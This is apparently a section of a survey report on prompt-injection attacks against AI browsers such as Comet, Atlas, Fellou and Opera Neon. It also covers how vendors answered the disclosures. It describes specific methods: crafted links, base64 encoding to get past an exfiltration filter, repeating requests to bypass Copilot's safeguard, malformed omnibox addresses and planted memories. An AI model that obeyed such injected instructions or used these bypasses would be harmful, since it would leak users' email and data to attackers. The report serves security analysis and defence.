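Brave found similar flaws in two other AI browsers. The first was Fellou, which Brave contacted on 20 August, the day it published its first report on Comet. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but treated visible text on the page as trusted. It also sent a page to its language model as soon as the user asked the assistant to go there, so the attack worked without a request for a summary. In the demonstration, the user asked Fellou to open a web page, and the assistant then opened Gmail, read the title of the latest email and sent it to another website. Willison considered this even worse than the screenshot attack. Brave's timeline does not include a reply or a fix for either attack.

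The second browser was Opera Neon, then in early testing and not open to the general public. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, describe a web page containing completely transparent text. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant read the text, opened the user's Opera account page, and sent the email address from that page to the attacker's server. This is almost the same as the first part of the Comet attack, but with a different company's account page.

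Opera's response is much better documented than Perplexity's. Its staff began investigating on 20 October and had a fix in use by that night. About five hours later, Brave confirmed that the demonstration no longer worked. Opera published its own account on 23 October, and Brave followed on 31 October. Opera rated the flaw as low-risk because of security features built into the browser. It also cited the 10% success rate and argued that the risk was lower still because an attacker would have to lure the user to a particular page and get them to give the right command. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since the command was an ordinary request for a summary. Because the success rate was low, Brave's confirmation has the same limitation as its 13 August test of Comet, unless Brave made a fairly large number of attempts.

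Sahib later wrote that the follow-up reports proved the Comet attack "wasn't a one-off case of bad security practices" and that the whole industry was at severe risk. The first claim is well supported, because three companies had built products in which text on a web page could make the assistant fetch private information from another site. The claim about the whole industry needs more evidence, because Brave published the attacks that worked but not a full list of the browsers it had tried.

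A 2026 University of Washington study gives a better idea of how common the problem is, because the researchers reported on all seven AI browsers they examined. They found that four, including Comet and Atlas, gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy. They carried out an attack only on Atlas and identified the conditions for one in the other three. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and Firefox's AI Mode, which could do the least, was the least risky.

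## CometJacking: a crafted link that sent out Comet users' data

In early October 2025 the Israeli security company LayerX published an attack on Comet that it called CometJacking. The attacker's instructions were in a link, whereas in Brave's attacks they were always on a page that the user had opened. When the user opened the link, Comet's assistant could collect the user's email and send it to a server that LayerX controlled.

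### A request written into a web address

A web address can include a query string, the part after a question mark, which passes information to the site. Search engines use it for search terms, so people can bookmark or share a search. AI assistants have copied the idea, and Microsoft (2026) lists links for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity that can include a written request. *Reprompt*, a report by the security company Varonis on a similar attack, explains that opening such a link can fill in the assistant's input box and run the request immediately, as if the user had typed it and pressed enter.

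A website can use this to offer its readers a "Summarize with AI" button, but whoever writes the link chooses the request. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests from 31 companies in links sent by email, all meant to make assistants remember the company favourably. These companies used the same kind of link as CometJacking, but for promotion rather than to obtain private data.

LayerX's link included a request to gather the user's data and send it away. It also gave a setting called "collection" a value that Perplexity did not recognise, which made the assistant consult its memory instead of searching the web. Some news reports, including one by The Hacker News, said that the malicious instruction was in the collection setting, but according to LayerX it was in the request.

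LayerX does not explain why an unrecognised value had this effect. "Collections" was an earlier name for what Perplexity now calls Spaces, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity redefines collections with Spaces, allowing default model settings*. A Space is a project with its own instructions, and users can turn off its web search so that the assistant consults only the files and sites they have chosen. Comet may have treated the unknown collection as an empty project with no web access, and fallen back on what it had stored about the user. If so, Perplexity could have blocked this method by rejecting unrecognised values.

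### From the click to the attacker's server

The assistant could draw on two sources of private data. The first was its memory. According to Perplexity's help page *Memory*, the assistant can also refer to the user's earlier questions and answers. Users can turn off either feature, and neither works in incognito mode. LayerX writes that routine tasks such as summarizing a page normally used only the page, so a setting that made the assistant use its memory was valuable to an attacker.

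The second source was the user's connectors. To use the one for Gmail and Google Calendar, a user must enable it in Perplexity's settings, sign in to Google and click "Allow". According to Morales's *Connecting Perplexity with Gmail and Google Calendar*, the connector can then read, write and send email, edit calendar events, and download the user's contacts and their organization's directory. Since the user had already granted these permissions, LayerX's link did not have to obtain a password.

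LayerX's sample request then told the assistant to run a Python program that would send the data to the attacker's server. Perplexity had checks to stop sensitive information from being sent out this way, but LayerX got past them by telling the assistant to encode the data in base64 first.

Base64 is a way of writing any data using 64 common characters. Email programs use it to send attachments through systems built for plain text. Anyone can reverse it without a key, so it is not encryption.

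Suppose the user's calendar includes the entry "Dentist at noon". A computer stores each character as eight bits, so the first three letters, "Den", take up 24 bits. Base64 divides these into four groups of six and writes each group as one character, which gives "RGVu". The whole entry becomes "RGVudGlzdCBhdCBub29u". A check that searches outgoing text for "dentist", or for anything that looks like an appointment, will find nothing, but the attacker can decode the string almost instantly.

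Perplexity could have made its check decode base64 before searching. But a language model can disguise text in many other ways, such as by translating it or writing it backwards. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked what would happen with base16, a similar encoding, once someone had dealt with base64. Willison's proposal to remove an agent's means of sending data out would be more reliable here, because the encoding would not matter if the assistant could not contact an unfamiliar server.

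### Where the program ran

LayerX does not say which computer ran the Python program. It probably ran on Perplexity's servers, because browsers do not normally run Python and Comet's language model runs on those servers. But LayerX writes of encoding data before it leaves the browser, which suggests the user's computer, though the wording may just be loose.

If the program ran on Perplexity's servers, the stolen email may have gone from Google to Perplexity and then to the attacker without passing through the user's computer. In that case, security software on that computer or on an employer's network could not have detected the transfer. But Perplexity would have been well placed to stop it by limiting which addresses such programs could contact.

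The link might also have worked in Chrome for someone signed in to Perplexity. The Gmail connector belongs to the user's Perplexity account, and Morales describes using it to search email from Perplexity generally, with some extra abilities in Comet. LayerX attributes the flaw to Comet and does not report testing the link in another browser.

### How much a single link could take

LayerX describes two demonstrations. In the first, a link made the assistant open the user's connected email account, copy all the messages and send them to LayerX's server. In the second, a link made it take all the user's calendar invitations, which could reveal who they met with and how their company was organized. LayerX also suggests, but did not demonstrate, that an attacker could have the assistant send emails in the user's name or search a company's shared files. The connector's permission to send email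 makes the first of these plausible.

The claim about copying all the messages goes further than the rest of the report supports. LayerX's sample request covers only emails, calendar entries and contacts that the assistant had "helped create". The report's opening examples are similar: an email the user had asked Comet to rewrite and an appointment they had asked it to schedule. If someone had used the assistant for three emails, the request would expose only those three. The sample request is also for a summary instead of the full text, and CyberInsider describes one demonstration as a summary of the user's emails.

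These accounts may be compatible. LayerX offers the sample only as an illustration, so it may have used broader requests in its demonstrations, and the connector had permission to read the whole mailbox. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so copying a large mailbox would probably take many steps. LayerX does not say how many messages its test account contained. The demonstration is good evidence that a link could extract private email, but not that one click could copy all of a large mailbox.

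LayerX's claim that Perplexity's memory stores passwords is more doubtful. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that Comet keeps passwords and card details on the user's own device. Perplexity also says it tries to keep health and financial details out of the assistant's memory. Neither of LayerX's demonstrations took a password, though an attacker might have found one if the user had typed it into a conversation or received it by email.

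Some coverage also exaggerated how easy the attack was. CyberInsider called it "zero-click", meaning that it required nothing from the victim. BetaNews' *Perplexity releases AI web browser, Comet, for free; security warnings follow* attributed the same term to LayerX, and a press report that Schneier quoted said that no user interaction was required. LayerX's own report says that the attacker must get the user to open a link. It adds that a web page could silently redirect the user to the malicious address. But the user would still have to visit that page, and both demonstrations seem to have used an ordinary click.

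The attack required a connector, which probably reduced the number of possible victims. Brave's August attack did not need one, because the assistant read Gmail in an ordinary tab. Requiring a click offered much less protection, since people open links all day. The link presumably led to Perplexity's real website, so the usual advice to check the domain name would not have helped.

### "Not Applicable"

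LayerX submitted its findings to Perplexity on 27 August 2025, a week after Brave published its first report. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the submission "Not Applicable". According to CyberInsider, LayerX sent two reports, one about prompt injection on 27 August and another about data exfiltration on 28 August, and Perplexity gave the same answer to both.

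That division may help explain the answer. Someone who read only the first report might have learned that a link could start a conversation with the assistant, as Perplexity intended. The second report alone might have shown that the assistant would encode a user's data and send it somewhere on request, which could look like a user moving their own files. The danger is obvious only when the two are combined. LayerX's public report is also vague about important details, including where the program ran and whether the stolen data came from memory or from the mailbox. If the private reports were equally vague, a busy reviewer could have misunderstood them.

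Still, if the attack worked as LayerX described, Perplexity was wrong to say that it had no security impact. The attack would have sent a user's private data to the server of the stranger who wrote the request. Perplexity presumably considered this harmful, since it had built checks to prevent roughly this outcome. It had also seen a similar result before Comet's launch, when Trail of Bits extracted the contents of a Gmail mailbox. Since the report was unclear, Perplexity should have asked questions before concluding that there was no security impact.

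Microsoft treated a very similar flaw as a vulnerability. Varonis found that a link could make Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, send out private information. Copilot's safeguard applied only to its first attempt at a request, so Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice. BeyondMachines reports that Varonis informed Microsoft on 31 August, four days after LayerX's submission to Perplexity, and that Microsoft patched the flaw more than four months later, on 13 January 2026. In June 2026, Varonis announced a similar attack on Copilot's search tool for companies.

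### Perplexity changes its answer

Perplexity gave a different account after LayerX went public. A spokesperson told TIME that LayerX's report had been poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification (Perrigo, 2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, 7 October). The spokesperson said that Perplexity "later identified the issue independently and patched it", that nobody had exploited the flaw, and that the company was working to prevent such miscommunication.

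This amounts to withdrawing the original answer, because a company does not need to patch something that has no security impact. It is also the best confirmation that LayerX had found a real flaw, since Perplexity had little reason to admit to one that did not exist. It is harder to judge whether LayerX ignored Perplexity's questions, because LayerX's report mentions only the rejection and the TIME article does not include a reply from LayerX.

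Perplexity did not give a date for the patch. If its account is correct, the patch came between LayerX's submission on 27 August and the article on 7 October. The date matters because Comet became free for everyone on 2 October, and a patch after that could have left new users exposed for several days.

Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025), published on the same day as LayerX's report, says Perplexity regarded the weakness as beyond its control to fix, which fits neither of Perplexity's other answers. The article does not quote Perplexity and relies heavily on LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, so it may reflect a misunderstanding. It also notes that LayerX sells a tool that scans websites for malicious links, which gave LayerX a particular interest in publicizing this kind of attack.

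Nobody outside Perplexity seems to have confirmed that the patch worked. Brave had retested Comet after each fix, but LayerX's report does not include a retest, and Perplexity did not tell TIME what it had changed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection but had not documented any safety evaluation results for Comet.

Perplexity had a similar dispute with another security company that autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how hidden text in a web page or Google document made Comet's assistant display a false message telling the user to upgrade. The message linked to a page designed to collect payment details. ActiveFence reported this on 16 September, and Perplexity marked the report "non-applicable" on 25 September. ActiveFence published its findings on 6 October. Three days later, Perplexity reclassified the flaw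 and raised its severity, and ActiveFence temporarily took down its post so that Perplexity could work on a fix.

In both cases, Perplexity dismissed a report, then publicly or privately accepted the flaw within days of the report's publication. Two cases are too few to show how Perplexity handled other reports, but they make it less likely that LayerX's wording was the whole problem. They also suggest that Perplexity's reviewers were too quick to dismiss attacks that relied on the assistant's normal features.

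Perplexity's original answer also caused it trouble with Amazon. On 31 October Amazon (2025) sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, complaining that Comet's agent did not identify itself when it used Amazon's store. Amazon also claimed that Comet put customers at risk, citing The Hacker News' article on CometJacking, which reports that Perplexity saw no security impact but does not mention a patch.

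### Words that arrive as the user's own

CometJacking differs from Brave's attacks in where the attacker's words entered the assistant's input. Hidden page text works only if the model mistakes it for an instruction. To encourage this mistake in one attack, the Trail of Bits auditors surrounded their text with labels that presented it as an explicit request from the user. LayerX didn't need such labels, because its link put the request where Comet expected the user's own.

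Some of the main defences against prompt injection therefore would not have helped. Marking page text as untrusted does nothing about a request that did not come from a page, and a model trained to prioritise the user's instructions would have given the attacker's request the same priority. A cautious model might still have refused, since few people want their email encoded and sent to an unknown server.

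In November 2025, Schneier cited CometJacking as a reason AI is not ready to serve as a personal assistant, and linked it to his argument about commands and data. CometJacking is a poor example of that problem, because Comet treated the attacker's words as the user's before the model processed them. NeuralTrust later exploited a related mistake in Atlas, whose omnibox could take a malformed web address for a user request.

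The mistake is closer to the one behind cross-site request forgery, since Comet did not check whether the user had meant to make the request. Ordinary code prevents many such attacks on websites, and similar measures were available for Comet. Varonis recommends treating the contents of links as untrusted, including any requests the links fill in for the user. Comet could have put the request in the input box and waited for the user to press enter, although some people would have pressed it without reading a long request. It could also have started every conversation opened from a link without access to memory or connectors. That would not have depended on the user's attention, but requests from legitimate links could not have used the user's email or calendar until the user restored access.

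## ChatGPT Atlas in its first week: documents, look-alike addresses and stored memories

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, the day Brave published its screenshot attack on Comet. Brave's post did not mention Atlas, but other people began attacking the new browser within hours. By 27 October they had published attacks that used shared documents, the clipboard, the omnibox and ChatGPT's memory. Most of the demonstrations were small, and press reports often confused what the researchers had done with what they thought an attacker might do.

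### Hidden text in a Google Doc

On launch day, a security researcher who posts as P1njc70r asked Atlas to analyze a long Google Doc. The researcher had put an instruction at the top of the document to answer "Trust No AI", followed by three devil emojis, and ChatGPT answered with only that. *ChatGPT Atlas prompt injection demonstration*, a blogger's note on the attack, calls the text invisible, while Tangermann, in *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes it as barely legible grey. The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the attack.

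The instruction worked like the hotel owner's white sentence. It applied only if someone asked for an analysis of the page, so it may have looked like a note on how to carry out the user's request.

The devil emojis made the injection obvious, but a real attacker would want the answer to look normal. A supplier could share a contract with a faint line asking assistants to leave out the cancellation fee, and a customer who relied on the summary might sign without knowing about the fee. The demonstration makes that attack plausible, but it is weaker evidence that a document could make Atlas send someone's email to a stranger. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and a request to say three words is not obviously malicious, so the model might follow it and still refuse a harmful one.

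Johann Rehberger used a document to make ChatGPT change the browser's theme. The change was harmless, but it showed that a document could make ChatGPT act in the browser as well as write a reply. Rehberger told The Register that OpenAI's controls made attacks harder, but that carefully written web content could still make Atlas repeat an attacker's text or use its tools.

In another test by The Register, Fellou leaked the subject line of an email, much as it had when Brave tested it, while Atlas and Comet did not. This was probably the week's best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it compared several browsers and involved private data. But a failed attack is weak evidence that a browser is safe, as Brave's retests of Comet had shown. Comet had also just failed Brave's screenshot test.

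### A phishing link on the clipboard

On 22 October, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published an attack that used the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text. Pliny had altered a website so that every button copied a phishing link. If Atlas's agent clicked a button there during a task, the link replaced whatever the user had last copied. Nolan explains that a user who later pasted the clipboard's contents into the address bar could end up on a fake login page and give away a password and even a one-time code.

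Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) reproduces Pliny's explanation of why this worked. Pliny thought OpenAI had clearly trained the agent to recognise prompt injections, but the agent never saw the link because it was in the page's JavaScript, the code that runs when someone clicks a button, not in the text the agent read.

The model clicked a button, and the page's code carried out the attack. This was not really prompt injection, because the model did not follow any text from the attacker. Fortune (2025) later grouped the trick with the Google Doc as an example of a few hidden words manipulating the agent, but in this case the attacker only had to mislead the user.

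The attack worked only if the user was in agent mode and the agent visited the attacker's site and clicked a button. The user then had to paste the link before copying anything else, and enter login details without noticing the unfamiliar address. A web page can also fill the clipboard when a person clicks a button in an ordinary browser, but the agent made this more dangerous because it could click buttons on unfamiliar sites while the user was doing something else.

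OpenAI closed this route within a week. Its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes for 28 October list a change that gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's. The notes do not credit Pliny or describe the change as a security fix, so OpenAI may already have been planning it. The change should work even if the model does not recognise the attack, because a link that the agent copies no longer appears when the user pastes.

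SquareX also found a way to attack users without fooling the model. It built a malicious browser extension that drew a fake assistant panel over the real one, first in Comet and then in Atlas. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the fake assistant could direct users to malicious sites or persuade them to run commands that gave an attacker lasting access to their computers. The user had to install the extension, but a malicious website could also display a fake panel.

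### A broken address that becomes a request

On 24 October NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack on Atlas's address bar. Most browsers send text that is not a valid address to a search engine. Atlas sent it to ChatGPT by default, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*, so a mistyped address that would produce useless search results in Chrome could become an instruction to ChatGPT in Atlas.

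The attack has four steps, which a NeuralTrust engineer describes in a blog post (Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*).

1. The attacker writes a string that starts like a web address, with "https" and a plausible site name. Instructions follow, with plus signs between the words, as in many real addresses.
2. The attacker includes a small error, such as a space between the two slashes, so that the string is not a valid address.
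3. The user pastes the string into the omnibox, expecting to visit the site named at the start.
4. Atlas cannot read the string as an address, so it sends the whole string to ChatGPT as the user's request.

ChatGPT then receives an instruction to visit a different site. The instruction is hard to distinguish from a real request, since text in the omnibox usually does come from the user. As with CometJacking, marking web pages as untrusted would not help.

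In NeuralTrust's demonstration, Atlas opened NeuralTrust's website in a new tab. The string in Jordà's post has spelling mistakes and leaves off the last letter of that website's address. If NeuralTrust used exactly this string, ChatGPT must have worked out the intended site. That would be good evidence that the language model chose the destination by interpreting the text, since software that only reads addresses would not have corrected the error.

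### What the agent did and what it might have done

Opening NeuralTrust's website did no harm, but Jordà suggests two ways to abuse the flaw. An attacker could put the string behind a "Copy link" button and use it to open a fake Google page that steals login details. Or the string could tell the agent to go to Google Drive and delete the user's Excel files. NeuralTrust did not demonstrate either attack, and The Hacker News called the scenario hypothetical.

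The phishing attack is close to what NeuralTrust showed, because the agent would only have to open a different site. But it has only a small advantage over ordinary phishing, since an attacker who can get someone to paste a string could instead give them a working link to the fake site. The broken address would mainly help fool people who check the site name, because the string can start with a name they trust.

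Deleting files would be more serious, because an ordinary link should not be able to do that, but it is much further from what NeuralTrust demonstrated. The user would have had to be in agent mode, and OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before many important actions. Google Drive also normally keeps deleted files in its bin for 30 days.

Some of these safeguards may have been unreliable. Atlas had a "Watch Mode" that was supposed to pause the agent if the user looked away from a sensitive site, but it did not seem to turn on when Willison tried it with GitHub and an online bank. In February 2026, OpenAI improved the switching between chat and agent mode so that fewer users would accidentally send chat messages to the agent. The same kind of accident might have sent a pasted string to the agent.

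Jordà also writes that Atlas applied fewer safety checks to text in the omnibox, although elsewhere in the post he says only that it "may" have done so. The demonstration doesn't show whether it did, because opening a website is so routine that Atlas may not have checked such requests from any source. NeuralTrust could have tested the claim by putting the same harmful instruction in a web page and in the omnibox and comparing the results.

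SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* suggests instead that Atlas gave the string extra trust because it had first treated it as an address. According to Jordà, Atlas trusted the string because it assumed that any request in the omnibox came from the user. If Jordà is right, the disguise got the user to paste the string but did not affect how Atlas treated it afterwards.

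Some coverage did not distinguish demonstrated harm from possible harm. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI monitor, classifies the finding as an "AI incident". Its AI-written explanation is that the harm "is realized as the vulnerability exists". The entry does not name a victim, and it classifies one news article about the same finding as only a hazard because the article does not report actual harm. Incident counts based on this database could therefore include a security company's test on its own website.

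### Getting the user to paste

Jordà writes that the user could paste or click the string. But clicking a link normally opens an address without using the omnibox, and NeuralTrust's worked example relies on pasting. Tangermann, in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI's New AI Browser*, contrasts this attack with those that hide instructions in web pages, which do not require the user to copy anything.

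This attack is harder to carry out than CometJacking, which needed only a click, because the attacker has to persuade each victim to paste the string. But people often paste addresses, and someone who used a "Copy link" button might not see the string until it was in the omnibox. Even then, they might look only at the site name at the start. The Register called the exploit "depressingly simple" in an article excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI Atlas Browser tripped up by malformed URLs*, which seems a fair description of the method itself.

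Pliny's clipboard trick could have made NeuralTrust's attack easier. A malicious page could have copied a string like NeuralTrust's to the clipboard when the agent clicked a button. If the user then pasted it into the omnibox, Atlas would have sent it to ChatGPT as a request. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this combination, but Atlas had both weaknesses in its first days.

### A fix without an announcement

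NeuralTrust found, confirmed and published the flaw on the same day. Its timeline lists no private report to OpenAI, so attackers could read about the method before OpenAI had a chance to respond. OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment.

Six days later, the published string no longer worked. *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Babu, 2025) reports that Atlas displayed a warning about prompt injection instead of opening the site, and concludes that OpenAI had probably fixed the flaw. The Atlas release notes do not list a fix, but OpenAI could have changed the model or its servers without releasing a new browser version.

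The warning about prompt injection suggests that Atlas still treated the string as a request, and that the model or a filter then detected the attack. Jordà's first recommendation was that Atlas should read addresses strictly and refuse doubtful ones instead of sending them to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had done this, Babu would probably have seen an error message about the address. Detection might miss a different wording, and Babu reports testing only the published one.

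Jordà also recommended making users choose between "Navigate" and "Ask", and labelling text as typed by the user or taken from an address. Ordinary code can do both, so Perplexity's view that these problems are bugs fits the omnibox flaw better than it fits hidden page text. In November, OpenAI added a setting that made Google the default search engine. A broken address would then probably have gone to Google as a harmless search, but users had to turn the setting on, and OpenAI listed it as an ordinary feature.

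### Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory

On 27 October LayerX, the company that disclosed CometJacking, announced what it called the first vulnerability affecting Atlas. Its chief executive, Or Eshed, called the attack "Tainted Memories". LayerX writes that the flaw also affected ChatGPT users in other browsers.

The attack starts with cross-site request forgery. When a user who is signed in to ChatGPT follows a link to a malicious page, the page sends a forged request that makes ChatGPT save the attacker's instruction in its memory. The user sees nothing unusual. When the user later asks an ordinary question, the model receives the stored instruction along with the question and may act on both.

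The forged request exploits a conventional web flaw and does not involve the language model. Websites commonly prevent such attacks by requiring each request to include a secret value that other sites cannot read. The later step is prompt injection, because the model cannot reliably distinguish a planted memory from a genuine one. Blocking forged requests would stop LayerX's attack, but someone might find another way to write to the memory. In December, OpenAI added a menu command that saved selected text from a web page to ChatGPT's memory. This command is much safer than accepting a forged request because the user chooses the text, but it gives text from web pages another way into the memory.

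The attack worked in any browser because the memory is stored in the user's ChatGPT account. An instruction planted through Chrome on a home computer could affect the same person's work in Atlas at the office. It would remain until the user found it in ChatGPT's settings and deleted it, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser Exploit Lets Attackers Plant Persistent Hidden Commands* (2025).

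LayerX argues that Atlas users were at greater risk because Atlas kept them signed in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few phishing pages. Staying signed in adds little risk for someone who already stays signed in to ChatGPT in Chrome.

LayerX demonstrated the attack on a user who was "vibe coding", or describing a program and leaving the AI to write it. The planted instruction caused ChatGPT to add code to the program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. LayerX describes this as remote code execution. That term usually suggests that an attacker can run code on someone's computer directly, but here the user had to ask for a program and then run it.

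LayerX also claims that an attacker could gain control of the user's account or browser, but its public demonstration does not show this. According to OpenAI's launch notes, agent mode could not read or write ChatGPT's memories. If that restriction worked, the planted instruction could not directly influence the agent while it clicked and typed in the user's accounts. It could still affect ordinary conversations, including requests for code.

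In the demonstration, ChatGPT added a warning to its answer. LayerX considered the warning easy to miss, and acknowledges that ChatGPT might block some attempts altogether. Michelle Levy, LayerX's head of security research, nevertheless said that tainted memories could cause harm "without tripping meaningful safeguards". That may be true if a small warning does not count as a meaningful safeguard, but LayerX does not say how often ChatGPT warned the user or refused.

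### How LayerX measured the phishing risk

LayerX's most widely repeated claim was that Atlas users were "up to 90% more exposed" to phishing than users of Chrome or Edge. LayerX based this on a test of 103 web attacks already in use, of which Atlas stopped 6, or 5.8%. In LayerX's earlier tests of other browsers, Edge had stopped 53%, Chrome 47%, Dia 46%, and Comet and Genspark 7% each.

LayerX does not explain how it calculated the 90%. The figure may come from the number of attacks stopped, since Atlas stopped 89% fewer than Edge. But exposure depends on the share of attacks that got through, which was 94% in Atlas, 53% in Chrome and 47% in Edge. By that measure, Atlas users were about 78% more exposed than Chrome users and about twice as exposed as Edge users.

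Atlas stopped far fewer attacks than Chrome or Edge, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. If the 103 attacks were a random sample, Atlas would probably stop between 3% and 12% of similar attacks. That range includes Comet's 7%, so the test does not show that Atlas was worse than Comet. But LayerX does not say how it chose the attacks or whether it used the same pages for each browser. Phishing pages often disappear within days, so tests run at different times may have used different pages.

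The test measured only whether the browser blocked dangerous pages, not whether a person would have entered a password on them or whether the agent would have followed instructions hidden in them. It also provides little evidence of how much safer another browser would have been against Tainted Memories, because browsers are best at blocking pages that someone has already identified as dangerous. An attacker who made a new page for this attack might well have reached Chrome users too.

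### What LayerX withheld

LayerX reported the memory flaw to OpenAI and left the technical details needed to repeat the attack out of its public account. This was sensible if OpenAI had not yet fixed the flaw, but it also kept other researchers from checking the most important step, in which a request from another website changed ChatGPT's memory. LayerX does not say where the request went or why ChatGPT accepted it. The published example of altered code does not prove that such a request changed the memory, because ChatGPT might have produced the same code if someone had added the instruction by hand.

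OpenAI does not seem to have answered LayerX publicly. LayerX does not date its private report or mention a reply or a fix. The Atlas release notes do not list a repair to the memory feature either, but OpenAI could have fixed ChatGPT's website without updating the browser. Babu could retest NeuralTrust's attack by pasting the published string, but LayerX did not publish enough detail for outsiders to retest the memory flaw.

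## Guardio's scam tests of Comet

In Guardio's *Scamlexity*, Nati Tal and Shaked Chen examined what an agent does on a dangerous page that the browser fails to block. LayerX's phishing test, two months later, counted only the dangerous pages that each browser blocked. Guardio sells consumers protection against online scams. Its report came out on 20 August 2025, the same day as Brave's first report on Comet, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*.

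Tal and Chen chose Comet because they considered it the only publicly available browser that clicked links and carried out tasks by itself. They tested jobs that Perplexity advertised, which ranged from "wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries", according to the AI Agent Index's *Comet*. Two of the tests used frauds that have fooled people for years. In the third, they hid text for the agent in a web page.

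### The fake shop and the bank email

Tal and Chen used a single request to Lovable, an AI website builder, to make a fake Walmart shop with realistic product listings and a working checkout. They opened the shop in Comet, as someone might after clicking a social media advert, and asked the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the assistant put the watch in the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking for confirmation. In others it detected possible fraud and refused, or stopped at the checkout and asked the user to finish.

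The request may have been more detailed than that. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025), which draws on Guardio's videos, reports that the researchers also told Comet to complete all the forms and the checkout. If so, the user had arguably approved the payment in advance, and it is less surprising that Comet didn't ask for confirmation. That instruction doesn't explain why Comet failed to notice that the shop was not Walmart's.

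iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports a more cautious result. When reporters tried shopping with Comet, it filled a cart but would not enter personal details or pay. The reporters may have worded the request differently than Guardio did, Perplexity may have changed Comet, or they may have seen one of Comet's cautious runs.

In the second test, Tal and Chen posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager and sent an email from a new ProtonMail account. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking the address, and treated the fake login page as genuine.

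Accounts differ on who entered the login details. The Hacker News (2025) and iTnews reported that Comet entered them itself. But Guardio writes that Comet prompted the user to enter them and helped fill in the form, and Moonlock also reports that Comet asked for the username and password. The user therefore still had to supply the password, so the agent did less on its own than in the fake shop.

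Comet removed two of the user's best chances to notice the fraud, because the user never saw the sender's address or looked at the link. The browser's address bar still showed the wrong site, but users have less reason to check it when their own assistant has just opened the page and asked them to log in.

Comet included Google Safe Browsing, which warns about sites that Google has identified as dangerous, but it blocked neither page. That isn't surprising for the shop, which the researchers had only just built, but real phishing pages often escape too. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, and took 4.5 days on average to do so. An agent therefore cannot assume that a page is safe just because the browser loaded it.

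### A CAPTCHA supposedly made for AI

In the third test, the user asked Comet to deal with a message that appeared to come from the user's doctor and linked to blood test results. The link led to a CAPTCHA, which websites use to keep out automated programs. Comet should have stopped there and left the CAPTCHA to the user.

Tal and Chen put invisible text on a page with a CAPTCHA. The text described the CAPTCHA as a special one that an AI could solve for its user by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a file. Guardio called the attack PromptFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which a fake CAPTCHA tricks people into running malicious code.

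The downloaded file was harmless. Guardio calls the result a drive-by download and correctly says that a criminal could have supplied malware instead. But a downloaded program usually does nothing until someone opens it, and Guardio does not report that Comet opened the file. Guardio also suggests that the same trick could make the agent email personal details or share the user's cloud files, but it does not report testing either.

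Guardio told The Hacker News that PromptFix also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI offered before it released Atlas. ChatGPT's agent clicked the button too, but the file ended up on an isolated virtual computer. This made the attack less risky than in Comet, which runs on the user's own machine.

### Deceiving an agent and injecting commands

The fake shop contained no instructions to an AI. It had the same kinds of buttons and forms as a legitimate shop, and the agent used them to do what the user had asked, but it was mistaken about who owned the shop. In Brave's Reddit attack, by contrast, the agent did things unrelated to the user's request because it followed instructions in a stranger's comment.

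PromptFix has features of both. It is prompt injection because the attacker used hidden text to instruct the agent. But the attacker gave the agent a false reason to believe that clicking the button would help complete the user's request, rather than telling it to abandon that request, so even an agent that always put its user's wishes first could fall for it. Guardio describes this tactic as an appeal to the agent's purpose of helping its user quickly and without hesitation.

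Guardio contrasts PromptFix with the usual form of prompt injection, and mentions hidden orders to ignore previous instructions and send out the user's credentials only as examples of the latter. Moonlock, however, reports that Guardio fooled Comet with such an order.

Researchers also differ on how prompt injection relates to social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. OpenAI defines all prompt injection as a type of social engineering. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses "social engineering" for attacks on agents that work by persuasion, without any prompt injection.

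Some companies put a filter between the agent and the web to catch hostile commands, and it might catch a hidden order to send out someone's email. But it has little to catch in PromptFix, which reads like a helpful note, and nothing in the fake shop, whose text could be an exact copy of Walmart's. Labelling the page as untrusted doesn't solve the problem either, since a shopper has to rely on an unfamiliar shop's page to buy from it.

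OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It gives the example of an email about a company restructuring, which claimed that the recipient's assistant had permission to submit an employee's name and address to a checking system. Outside researchers reported this attack in 2025, and it worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

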